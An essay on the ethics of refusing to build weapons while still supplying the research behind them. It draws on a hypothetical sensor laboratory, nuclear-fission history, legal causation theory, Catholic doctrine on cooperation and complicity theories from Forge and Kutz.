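# Refusing to build the weapon while supplying the research behind it

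## From research to weapon, and what a partial refusal leaves out

In weapons work, a partial refusal means declining to build a weapon while still supplying research that makes it possible. A physicist may turn down a bomb project but go on publishing nuclear measurements. A company may sell a component to an arms manufacturer but decline to fit it to a missile. The AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involves a version of the same choice. People who refuse in this way usually think they have kept out of something important. Their critics reply that they have kept out of very little, because someone else finishes the weapon anyway.

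Upstream research is the knowledge, methods or components that a weapon depends on but that are not yet a weapon. The final weaponization step turns this research into a usable weapon by fitting, arming or adapting it for attack. A partial refusal applies to that step but not to the upstream research.

### The stages from research to use

Governments that buy weapons divide the work into stages. The US Department of Defense has unusually explicit definitions of its stages, each with a budget code. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) reprints these definitions.

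The Pentagon defines basic research (code 6.1) as the study of fundamentals "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the international handbook for research statistics, uses almost the same wording. The Pentagon's definition also requires the work to fall in fields related to long-term national security needs, so the funder can have a military purpose at this stage even if the researcher has none.

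Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need" but stops short of developing a particular system. Advanced technology development (6.3) produces components and subsystems and tries them out in prototypes, to prove that the technology works rather than to make equipment for troops. Prototypes are then tested in realistic conditions (6.4). Engineering and manufacturing development (6.5) precedes full-rate production and includes live-fire tests. According to the US National Academies, this is when the components and subsystems become one complete system. Production and deployment follow, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions* lists one further phase, operations and support. Use in combat is outside these stages and depends on the decisions of governments and commanders.

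Defence officials treat the first three codes as the pool of knowledge for future weapons, and most of the later codes as the application of that knowledge. The first three are fairly cheap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they received $18.9 billion in the 2025 financial year, or 13% of the main research and development budget. The largest share, 37%, went to a later code, 6.7, which covers upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production.

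Most partial refusals fall somewhere between 6.3 and 6.5, where separate components become one armed system. The boundary is blurred because advanced technology development (6.3) already includes joining subsystems into prototypes for field experiments, and the Pentagon wants these projects to aim for procurement. A laboratory can therefore truthfully say that it has never built a weapon even if it has helped demonstrate one. Demand for research also continues after troops have the weapon. Upgrades can draw on newer work, so a supplier may face the same choice again with each one.

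### The sensor laboratory

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory spends several years improving target recognition in the sensors it makes, so that they pick out the kind of object a user is looking for more often and mistake other things for it less often. An arms manufacturer asks the laboratory to fit the sensor to a guided munition. The staff decline because they do not want to build weapons. But they keep improving the sensor and selling each new version to the manufacturer, whose engineers have told the staff that they will do the fitting themselves. The manufacturer is therefore the integrator, the party that carries out the final weaponization step. Later, an army fires the munition at people it has no right to kill.

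The staff cannot plead ignorance, because they know what the manufacturer will do with the sensor, though not when an army will fire the munition or at whom. But perhaps a rival sells an equivalent sensor, or the manufacturer could make do with last year's version. The sensor may have mostly civilian buyers. The army may be fighting a just war and have committed one terrible act within it. Each of these possibilities, if true, would change some people's judgment of the laboratory.

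### Past, continuing and commissioned supply

People who talk about scientists who "refused to build the bomb" tend to conflate three situations. The researcher may have done the work before anyone foresaw a weapon, may keep supplying research after the weapon becomes foreseeable, or may do research that someone ordered for the weapon.

The Austrian physicist Lise Meitner is well known for refusing to work on the atomic bomb, but she had already contributed to the research behind it. Between 1934 and 1938 she worked in Berlin with the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Straßmann on what happens to uranium when neutrons strike it. They expected to find elements heavier than uranium. Meitner, whose family was Jewish, had to flee Germany in mid-1938, and that December Hahn wrote to her in Sweden that the products of their experiments behaved like barium, a much lighter element. Over the New Year she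 and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Kant (2022), in *Research and Use of Nuclear Energy*, stresses that physicists in these years wanted to understand how the nucleus holds together and were not looking for a usable source of energy. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Physicists did not generally see that fission might make a bomb until the spring of 1939.

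The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried earlier. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. But he had not yet reached uranium in his search for a suitable element, and leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable, as it was with the mechanisms he then had in mind. It would be a stretch to say that Meitner should have foreseen a weapon from her own results before 1939.

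When Lise Meitner was invited to join the bomb project, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The US National Park Service dates this to 1942. Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, following Ruth Sime's biography, gives 1943 and describes an invitation to work with Frisch and British colleagues at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. The later date fits better, since Los Alamos only opened that year. The magazine The Wire traces her refusal to her experience of the First World War, and in her 1963 lecture *Lise Meitner Looks Back* she did recall serving as a radiologist in Austrian hospitals at the front.

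Whatever her reasons, she could withhold only her labour from the project, because her explanation of fission had been in print since February 1939. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos during the war, later wrote, in a passage that Time printed, that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals".

The philosopher Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich held that everyone who contributed to the discovery of fission shares responsibility for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Kant, who quotes him, agrees. This is easier to accept as a claim about what discoverers owe afterwards than as blame for people who could not have foreseen how their work would be used. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a German physicist whom Kant also quotes, described roughly such a duty. He held that scientists are responsible for the means they put into other people's hands and should at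 least think about how to change the political order that receives them.

A researcher who is still supplying results can withhold some of them. In February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that fission might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, that bombs might follow, and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing. Joliot's team published anyway. In March they reported that fission does release neutrons, and in April, after a direct request to wait, they estimated how many. As Weart reconstructs their reasons, Joliot believed in open science, the team thought industrial power was much closer than any weapon, and they doubted that every other laboratory would keep quiet. The April paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

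Unlike Meitner, Joliot had heard the warning before he published. But he knew only that a weapon was possible, and he thought the possibility remote, whereas the sensor laboratory's staff know of a specific munition and buyer. "Once the weapon is known" covers a wide range of knowledge, and it seems reasonable to expect more caution from suppliers who are more certain of the weapon.

Commissioned research is meant from the start to serve a weapon or a weapons programme. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Thomsen's *Physics and Military Research* describes a petition whose signatories promised neither to seek nor to accept the programme's money. Those physicists refused at the research stage, where a partial refuser keeps working.

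The content of research does not always show whether it is part of a weapons effort. Hahn insisted after the war that his wartime research had nothing to do with an atomic bomb, because his institute studied only the products of fission. Kant calls this true in principle but a little naive. The same measurements would have been ordinary chemistry in a peacetime university, but Hahn belonged to the group of physicists and chemists that the German army's ordnance office had assembled, and its organizers had made the connection with possible new weapons clear at the outset.

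The sensor laboratory, as described, is a case of continuing supply. It would be a case of past supply if its staff had published their method years earlier, for use in sorting fruit, and then left the field. If the manufacturer had paid for the improvement to get a better munition, the research would be commissioned, and the refusal would cover little more than the assembly.

### Two meanings of "does it matter"

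The laboratory's refusal could matter in two ways. It could change the outcome, if the munition arrives later, works less well or kills fewer people. It could also leave the laboratory with less to answer for than if it had also fitted the sensor to the munition. The refusal may do one without the other. If the manufacturer's engineers fit the sensor as quickly and as well as the laboratory would have, the refusal changes nothing about the attack, though one can still argue that it changes the laboratory's part in it. If the engineers struggle and the munition comes two years late, the refusal has changed the outcome, but the laboratory still made and sold the sensor that guided the munition to its victims.

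How much the laboratory seems to have held back also depends on what its refusal is compared with. Defenders of a partial refusal tend to compare it with doing everything, including the fitting, and conclude that the laboratory has held something back, while critics tend to compare it with selling the manufacturer nothing and conclude that it has held back rather little. Because they are making different comparisons, the two sides can argue for a long time without addressing each other's point.

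A few terms help keep the two questions apart. The principal wrong is the wrongful act that others contribute to, here the unjust killing. A contribution is anything an agent does that helps bring that act about, whether or not the agent wants it to happen. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Not every contribution is complicity. The utility that supplies electricity to the munitions factory contributes, but few people would call it complicit.

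Counterfactual difference is the gap between what happens if an agent acts and what would have happened otherwise. Replaceability is how readily someone else would make the same contribution if the agent didn't. When replaceability is high, the counterfactual difference is usually small, but the agent has still made the contribution. A laboratory whose sensor is used in a munition has contributed to that weapon, even if a rival would otherwise have supplied the sensor.

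Joliot's doubt that other laboratories would keep quiet was a judgement about replaceability, but another case from the fission story points the other way. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If he is right, withholding one result, well upstream of any weapon, can make a large difference when nobody else supplies the same thing.

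People who have thought about partial refusals hold five main views of them:

- The integrator and whoever uses the weapon carry most of the responsibility, because their free choices come last, so a supplier who stops before that point has much less to answer for.
- Anyone who supplies the research while knowing what it is for already takes part in making the weapon, and declining the last step excuses little.
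- Only the difference made to the outcome counts, which leaves a refusal that changes nothing in the world without moral weight.
- A refusal can have worth even when it prevents no harm, for instance as a matter of integrity or as a protest.
- Refusing can itself be a mistake, if the weapon would have protected people or if those who take over the work do it with less care.

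## The view that the last step carries most of the responsibility

If the sensor laboratory's staff had to defend themselves after the unjust attack, they would probably first point out that other people built and fired the munition. Those who draw the moral line at the final weaponization step think this is a good defence, but that it would be much weaker if the staff had fitted the sensor themselves.

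People who hold this view rely on three premises. The integrator chooses freely and with full knowledge to build a weapon, so the harm is mainly the integrator's doing. Unlike integration, which serves only to build the weapon, research has many uses. And a researcher can foresee a harm without intending it.

### The later agent's free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked how people distinguish the cause of an event from the other conditions it needed. A fire needs oxygen, but people name the lightning or the dropped cigarette as its cause. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, reduces their answer to two principles: people look for abnormal circumstances and for free, deliberate human choices. If someone deliberately exploits a situation that another person created, the later choice breaks the causal link between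 the earlier person and the harm. Hart and Honoré thought it could do so even when the later choice was likely.

In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die when a second man, who has nothing to do with the first, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man caused the fire, but that if a light breeze had revived the flames, people would blame the first. Summers reports that when McClure and colleagues tested this, participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind. In later experiments, people still preferred the human cause when the physical one was just as likely to produce the result.

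This is evidence about how people assign causes, and Summers thinks the theory explains judges' reasoning but doesn't justify it. Honoré offered a justification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). He argued that if everyone whose actions made an outcome possible were responsible for it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant. People would lose the sense that some achievements and failures are distinctively theirs. By the same reasoning, the munition would be as much the work of the laboratory and its staff's former physics teachers as of the engineers who built it.

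Honoré's argument is a good reason not to trace responsibility back without limit, but a weaker reason to stop at the very last choice, because a tutor who coaches a pupil for one particular examination gets some credit when the pupil passes.

Hart and Honoré themselves made exceptions for later choices that the first person invited. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* describe two. The first person is still causally connected to the harm if they provided an opportunity that people are known to exploit, as when someone leaves a car unlocked in an area full of car thieves, or if they gave the second person a reason to act, such as a bribe. And according to the passage that *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes, the rule covers only a later agent who "is not acting in concert with" the earlier one. The laboratory has a continuing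 arrangement with the manufacturer, and its staff have heard the engineers' plans. That may fall short of acting in concert, but the engineers are not strangers who came along by chance.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected more generally that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, the less it cuts the link, even if it is fully voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies his principle to Field, an English murder case. The defendant, who stood to inherit from the victim, secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky in the hope that it would kill him. The victim chose to drink and knew what he was drinking, yet the jury convicted the defendant and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Feinberg's principle explains that result fairly easily, since the defendant had spent months making the choice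 likely, but the result is hard to explain if a free and informed choice always cuts the link. The laboratory's staff have manipulated nobody and do not want anyone dead, but the engineers have announced that they will fit the sensor, which makes their choice about as expectable as a choice can be.

The laboratory's staff do not know that the army will attack people it has no right to kill, so the laboratory's link to the killing is much weaker than its link to the munition. This helps the laboratory's case, but it helps the manufacturer's too. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a later person must usually have intended the harm, or at least been reckless about it, to break the legal causal link between an earlier person and the harm. Engineers who fit a sensor to a munition do not normally intend an unlawful killing. The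 army's choice breaks the link, and it would do so even if the laboratory had fitted the sensor itself. The last free choice therefore doesn't explain why declining to fit the sensor should matter.

Breaking the causal link does not end all responsibility either. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man sets explosives against a prison wall, foreseeing that the blast will kill a guard, and lights the fuse. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for fun. Under the standard legal doctrine, the first man did not cause the guard's death, but few people would say he bears no responsibility. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, who firmly defended the idea that the last free agent bears responsibility, added that any accomplices share it. Whether a supplier is an accomplice depends on other tests, including legal tests of knowledge and purpose.

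### Many uses and one use

The claim about uses does distinguish the laboratory from the integrator. A sensor that recognizes objects might guide a munition, sort fruit or help clear a minefield, and on this view the people who apply it decide how it is used. Once the integrator's engineers have built it into a munition, its purpose is settled.

In 2009 a scientist facing this problem wrote to the website AskPhilosophers. The scientist's work might lead to odour sensors that could target enemies or find landmines, and to combat robots or better artificial limbs. The funding source did not reliably show how the work would be used. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for projects that helped amputees, while some work funded by the civilian National Science Foundation had probably ended up in military operations. In the first reply, the philosopher Miriam Solomon (2009) doubted that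 anyone can completely control how others apply scientific work, and suggested trying to make its first applications good ones.

A supplier of research with many uses might be excused for two reasons. Stopping the research would sacrifice the good uses along with the bad, and supplying it is little evidence of what the supplier wants. Both reasons apply to Hart and Honoré's waiter, who sets out the table knife that a diner then uses in a stabbing. Restaurants need knives, and nobody infers that the waiter wanted someone to be stabbed.

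Both reasons are much weaker when the supplier knows the buyer and the buyer's purpose. A waiter who hands over a knife after the diner has said whom he means to stab is in a very different position from one who suspects nothing. The laboratory can refuse the manufacturer and still sell to fruit packers and mine-clearing teams, so the good uses need not suffer. Its staff have also been told how this buyer plans to use the research.

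The defence is stronger for published research, because an author cannot choose who reads it. If Joliot's team had not published its neutron measurements, physicists interested in industrial power would have lost them too. The defence is also stronger for the laboratory's general improvements to the sensor, which benefit every customer, than for the sale of the improved sensor to this customer.

The other half of the premise, that integration has only one use, needs some qualification, because an army can rightfully fire a munition at an invading column or wrongfully fire the same munition at a hospital. Still, once a sensor is fitted to a munition, every use is an attack, whereas a sensor on a shelf could be used for something else. That difference matters less if the sensor was going to the munitions factory anyway.

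### Harm foreseen but not intended

Many philosophers think it worse to intend a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. Thomas Pogge, replying to the same scientist on Solomon's page, contrasts ruining a friend's competitor in order to help the friend with helping the friend while knowing that this will ruin the competitor. Pogge adds that philosophers disagree about how much the distinction matters.

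Some researchers rely on this view. William Rapaport, a philosopher turned computer scientist, recalls a Quaker colleague who thought she could accept military funding because her work was not aimed at killing people. She also thought it better that the military give its money to her than to someone with other ideas. Benjamin Kuipers, another Quaker, had done military-funded research on how computers could follow directions. He decided he could not in good conscience keep taking the money, and moved into medical applications. Evidently, people who share pacifist convictions can still disagree about how much the distinction between doing research and building weapons excuses.

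Catholic moral theology has the most detailed account of how responsibility applies to people who help wrongdoers. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the proposition that a servant commits no mortal sin if, out of fear, he knowingly helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman. The servant may not want the rape. In the next century Alphonsus Liguori, an Italian priest whose definitions later textbooks largely adopted, distinguished two ways of helping. Formal cooperation "concurs in the bad will of the other" and is never permissible. Material cooperation contributes only to the other person's bad action, without the helper intending it, and is sometimes permissible.

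Theologians disagree about what counts as formal cooperation. Germain Grisez, in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, requires the helper to share at least some of the wrongdoer's bad intention, whether as an end or as a means. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, thinks Liguori's definition was wider. Liguori counted a frightened servant who carries love letters to his master's mistress as a formal cooperator, even though the servant need not share the master's aim. As Flannery explains it, some acts make sense only as part of the wrongdoer's plan. Handing a surgeon the instruments for a wrongful operation is part of that plan, while a receptionist's keeping visitors out of the operating room, as they would for any operation, may not be.

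On either reading, the laboratory's general work on the sensor is not formal cooperation in the killing. The staff do not intend an unjust attack, and there are reasons to improve the sensor that don't involve one. Tuning the sensor to the munition's speed and likely targets would be closer to formal cooperation on Flannery's reading, because the munition is the only reason to do that work. Even then, it would be formal cooperation only if the munition were part of a wrongful plan. If the army might use the munition lawfully, staff who help make it have not joined in planning a murder.

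A partial refusal gives much less protection if the manufacturer is knowingly arming an army for unlawful attacks. Grisez describes Christine, who manages an agency for temporary workers. A client wants some of the staff to provide sexual services. Christine wants nothing to do with prostitution, so she arranges for an escort service to supply those workers and only handles the bills. Grisez calls this formal cooperation, because she intends the escort service to do its part as her means of getting the contract. Laboratory staff would be in much the same position if they saved the order by finding another firm to do the fitting. Their position would be different if they only sold the sensors and would not mind if the manufacturer left them in a warehouse.

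### Liguori's conditions for material cooperation

Cooperation that is merely material can still be seriously wrong. Grisez insists in *Christian Moral Principles* that people who cooperate in this way still bear responsibility, "perhaps grave responsibility", for what they help bring about. Barrera, in *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms*, cites a scale from American commercial law that assigns the most blame to those who intend a loss, less to those who know about it, and the least to those who are negligent. The laboratory's staff know about the munition, but they are at most negligent, or perhaps reckless, about the unjust attack.

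Liguori allowed material cooperation if the act was good or morally neutral in itself and the helper had a just reason for it. That reason had to be proportionate to the seriousness of the other person's wrong and to how closely the help was connected to it.

Improving and selling a sensor looks morally indifferent in itself. Liguori said the same of holding a ladder for a thief, since people also hold ladders for good ends. But Flannery points out that Liguori treated taking small presents to a prostitute on a master's behalf as intrinsically evil, although people also deliver presents for good ends. Thomas Aquinas, whom Liguori accepted as an authority here, denied that any voluntary act is indifferent once its circumstances are considered. Much therefore depends on how the sale is described. It is easy to justify as "selling a sensor", but if the description adds that the buyers will put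 the sensor in a munition for this army, the sale is acceptable only if arming this army is acceptable.

The staff should have no trouble finding a just reason. They need their salaries, the sales may pay for civilian research, and the army may need the munition to defend its country. This condition excludes reasons that are bad in themselves, such as wanting the attack to happen.

Proportion is harder to satisfy because unjust killing is about as grave as a wrong can be. However, the staff do not know that it will happen, and Grisez treats uncertainty about a bad effect as weakening the case against cooperating. Closeness is harder to judge. The encyclopedia article *Sin, Cooperation in* calls help proximate when it is intimately connected with the wrongful act, as an anaesthetist's help is with a sinful operation. The help of a nurse who only prepares the instruments is remote. The laboratory's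 staff resemble the nurse in that they finish their work well before the attack, but their sensor picks out the target during the attack, which is more like what the anaesthetist does.

Closeness can also mean how few choices by other people lie between the contribution and the harm. The manufacturer has to build the munition, a government has to buy it and a commander has to order the attack. If the laboratory did the fitting, one of those choices would disappear. On Liguori's scheme, roughly, the partial refusal puts one more decision between the staff and the killing, so a somewhat weaker reason can justify the sale. The staff still need a reason, and a strong one if they have grounds to expect unlawful attacks.

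The strength of their reason depends partly on their alternatives. Barrera calls material cooperation "avertible" when the helper could achieve the same or nearly the same goals without the harmful effects, and he ranks persisting in it as the most blameworthy kind. A laboratory with plenty of civilian customers could probably give up the manufacturer's order without much hardship, so the civilian market that supports the many-uses defence makes this sale harder to justify. A laboratory that would have to close without the order has a better excuse.

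Grisez also thinks that Liguori overlooked how repeated cooperation affects the people who cooperate. His example is Pedro, who buys produce for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat their migrant workers. Pedro accepts the mistreatment only as a side effect of doing his job, but it gradually comes to seem less important and less repugnant to him. He would also find it hard to campaign against the growers while buying from them. Similarly, as the laboratory's staff deliver one version after another, they might eventually stop seeing what was wrong with the fitting.

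Permissible cooperation can also leave people with further duties. Barrera argues that people who foresee harm from a justified action must still mitigate it as far as they can, and are to blame if they do not. The staff might press the manufacturer to limit which armies receive the munition, and stop maintaining the sensors if an army misuses them. A laboratory that declined to do the fitting and then took no further interest would fail this requirement even if it met all of Liguori's conditions.

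### Remote contributors in just-war theory

Some philosophers of war argue that people whose contribution to an unjust war is too small or too remote are not liable to attack, which appears to support the laboratory. Traditionally, just-war theorists held that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers but not civilians. Their revisionist critics apply the same rule in war as in ordinary self-defence, under which people who wrongfully contribute to an unjust threat become liable to attack, meaning that they lose their right not to be killed. This seems to make targets of many civilians, including munitions workers and people who write in favour of the war. Helen Frowe accepts that many civilians on the unjust side have forfeited this right. Others resist this conclusion, and Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) quote three of them in *Causal Contribution in War*. Jeff McMahan says that an army medic who treats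 an unjust combatant makes a contribution "too remote for it to be an act of war". Seth Lazar says that very few non-combatants are causally responsible enough for unjustified threats to be liable. Cécile Fabre holds that each person's contribution must reach a threshold of causal significance on its own.

These are claims about who may be killed. They support conclusions about blame only if whatever makes a contribution too small or too remote to justify killing someone also makes that person less blameworthy. This has some plausibility, since both judgments concern a person's part in a wrong, and people tend to blame distant contributors less. But it takes a great deal to justify killing someone. If a woman lends her car to a man who she knows will use it in an armed robbery, the police may not shoot her for it, yet she is plainly to blame. Beebee and Kaiserman also list the culpability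 of a person's intentions and the evidence the person had as factors in liability, separate from causal contribution. Blame may depend more on these than on the size of the contribution, and the laboratory's staff have good evidence of where their sensors are going.

Beebee and Kaiserman also complain that writers on this subject rarely explain what they mean by a significant or remote contribution. They ask whether the medic is more or less remote from the threat than a mechanic in the factory that made the soldier's ammunition, and see no way to answer without a theory of causal contribution. They propose one, and Michael Moore has claimed that causation weakens along a chain of events. Without such a theory, writers may call people's contributions "too remote" simply because they had already decided to spare those people.

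Even given a theory, the comparison with war might not favour the laboratory over the integrator, whose engineers are usually civilians too. If very few non-combatants contribute enough to be liable, as Lazar says, most of the engineers who fit sensors to munitions are probably not liable either.

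## The view that knowingly supplying the research is already participation

Some critics of partial refusal think that the sensor laboratory's staff took part in making the munition before anyone asked them to fit the sensor, because they sold it knowing where it was going. Refusing to fit it looks minor by comparison. These critics use different arguments, however, and some of the arguments condemn many more suppliers than others do.

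### Designs that outlast their purpose

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), the philosopher John Forge imagines a weapons researcher who protests that she harms nobody by doing experiments and calculations. Forge agrees that she doesn't directly break the rule against harming people without justification. But he adds another rule, the "means principle", which forbids knowingly supplying the means of harm unless the harm is justified.

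A researcher whose country faces a brutal invader seems to have a justification for weapons research. Forge answers that other people can go on building from her design long after the invasion is over. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to protect the Soviet Union, and sixty years later he told The Times how much it distressed him to see such rifles kill peaceful people. His design has outlasted the rifles made in the 1940s. Szilard pressed for an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. Germany never did, and one of the designs that came out of the American project is now part of the world's thermonuclear arsenals.

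Forge denies that any weapons help only defenders, so researchers could not avoid aiding aggressors by working only on defensive ones. A missile shield can protect a country from a first strike, but it can also protect an aggressor from retaliation. Precision-guided weapons can help an attacker destroy a bridge and spare the hospital beside it, or hit the hospital deliberately. If Forge is right, a better sensor reduces mistakes in hitting whatever target the user chooses, which weakens any consolation the laboratory's staff might have taken from its accuracy.

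Forge has become stricter over the years. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) he allowed the work if there was a strong assurance that it would serve only just means in a just cause. In 2007 he permitted it only under an immediate threat of aggression, and he wanted researchers to keep the patents, license them until the threat had passed and then have the weapons destroyed. He conceded that this might sound utopian. In a review of a later book by Forge, Leveringhaus reports that Forge now finds applied weapons research neither permissible nor excusable. Forge thinks designers could justify the work only if they knew that their weapon would prevent at least as much harm as it caused, and that they cannot know what people will do with a design decades later.

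This argument is incomplete because lasting designs can arm later defenders as well as later aggressors. Forge accepts, for the sake of argument, that the North Vietnamese were right to defend their homeland with the AK-47. If nobody can know how people will use a design, nobody can know that it will do more harm than good. Forge needs a further premise, that people must give a justification before supplying the means of harm but need none for withholding the means of protection. Many people would reject that premise. The ethicist Jai Galliott has debated Forge's conclusion with him.

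If Forge is right that designs last, though, partial refusers tend to hold back the wrong part. Firing the munition destroys the fitted sensor, but the manufacturer can reuse the method for recognizing targets in later munitions. The difference is one of degree, because fitting the sensor also produces some lasting know-how. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009), Forge draws a similar lesson for regulators. He thinks they do better the higher up the "knowledge spectrum" their controls take effect.

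It is less clear that Forge would call the laboratory's work weapons research. He defines weapons research as research that aims to design new or improved weapons or the ancillary equipment needed to use them. He calls research with some other main purpose "dual use" if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design a weapon. One of his examples is a technique for spraying bacteria on gypsy moths, which could also be used to spray anthrax.

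A sensor with mostly civilian buyers resembles the spraying technique. But tuning the sensor to a particular munition is weapons research by Forge's definition, and he does not count the components of real weapons systems as dual use. Anyone who sells the finished sensor to the manufacturer knowingly supplies a means of harm, so the means principle applies directly to the sale, even though it isn't research.

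The general improvements are the hardest to judge. Forge has written that someone who takes a rifle apart out of curiosity is doing weapons research if he foresees, or should have foreseen, that others will use his work to re-create the design. Applied strictly, this standard would make the laboratory's ordinary work weapons research on the day the manufacturer's engineers explained their plans, even if the staff kept doing the same work and the fruit packers got the same sensor. It seems more sensible to object to the sale than to the research.

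### Wiener's refusal to send a paper

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to supplying even a single paper. During the war he had worked on a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. Less than two years after the war, a research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee, a wartime government body. Wiener refused, and explained why in an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

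Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this was not necessarily innocent. He thought the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He also saw no defensive value in guided missiles, which he thought could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately". He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he concluded that he had to take responsibility for choosing whom he told about his ideas.

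Wiener did not want the military to make that choice for him. He was willing to censor himself, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". Wartime secrecy had kept scientists on related projects, and sometimes on the same project, from talking to each other. He feared that continuing this secrecy in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science.

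His judgment of guided missiles now looks wrong, since armed forces also use them to shoot down bombers and sink warships. But the rest of his reasoning doesn't depend on it. A scientist who knows why a particular person wants the information can ask whether that purpose is acceptable, even if missiles have other uses.

Wiener admitted his refusal would not keep the paper from the engineer, who could get it from the government with enough effort. He called the refusal a protest "pro forma", and was glad the paper was out of print because this gave him an occasion to raise the issue. In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought Wiener's critics had lower moral standards than Wiener but better logic.

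Near the end of the letter, Wiener went further, saying he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". That would include results nobody else had yet, so withholding them could make a real difference. But it would also keep them from peaceful readers, which refusing one engineer did not do.

Unlike Wiener's old paper, each new version of the laboratory's sensor gives the manufacturer something it does not already have. By Wiener's standard, the staff should have stopped selling to the manufacturer when its engineers told them about the munition, unless they were prepared to defend this army's use of it.

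### Taking part without making a difference

Wiener regarded giving information to a missile builder as taking part in the bombing. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, has a theory of what taking part involves. One of his main cases is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that the absence of any one of them would have changed nothing. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds every participant accountable for the firestorm. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, nobody would be accountable for it.

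Kutz connects each airman to the firestorm through a "participatory intention", the intention to do one's part in something people are doing together. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), explains the idea with Kutz's example of a picnic. One person buys the wine and another buys the cheese, and the picnic explains both purchases. Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, people are accountable for wrongs in which they intentionally take part, "independently of the actual difference I make".

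If the laboratory and the manufacturer are making munitions together, the laboratory doesn't leave the project by turning down one of the jobs, just as someone who buys the wine for a picnic but won't carry the basket is still taking part in the picnic. The refusal might affect how other people should respond to the staff, because Kutz thinks the right response depends on a participant's position, but the staff would still be accountable.

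The laboratory's staff would answer that they reject the project's aim and so are not part of it. Kutz discusses two people who might say the same. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. He may be sceptical of the company's aims, but Kutz thinks his constant dealings with it are enough to give him a participatory intention. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does research in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does makes sense only if she also intends to serve the department's goal.

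Rejecting the aim of a joint project is therefore not enough to avoid participating in it, at least for people who work for the organization or take its money. The sensor laboratory, however, is a separate business. Under Kutz's test of intelligibility, tuning the sensor to the munition is participation but the general research is not, which is roughly the same distinction that Flannery's reading of formal cooperation gave.

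The sale is harder to classify. In *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz mentions contracts, along with conspiracies and employment, as contexts that link people in a common pursuit. But the parties to a contract may share only the exchange of goods for money. If the laboratory has agreed to keep supplying sensors that work in this munition, it has made the munition partly its own project, whereas a single catalogue sale commits it to much less.

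Even then, the shared project is making a munition, not killing unjustly. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000), Kutz distinguishes joint action from facilitation, in which one person aids another's wrong without intentionally promoting it. The laboratory's relation to the attack fits that description. In the most distinctive part of his theory, Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a joint action even if their own contribution made no difference. That argument therefore applies better to the laboratory's role in arming the army than to its role in the killing.

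Pauer-Studer worries instead that Kutz's answer to Miriam depends too much on what Miriam can psychologically manage to believe about herself, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether a person can coherently describe their job as harmless, given the norms and goals of the institution they work for. This test deals with self-deception, but it ties complicity more closely to membership, and the laboratory's staff are not members of the army or the manufacturer.

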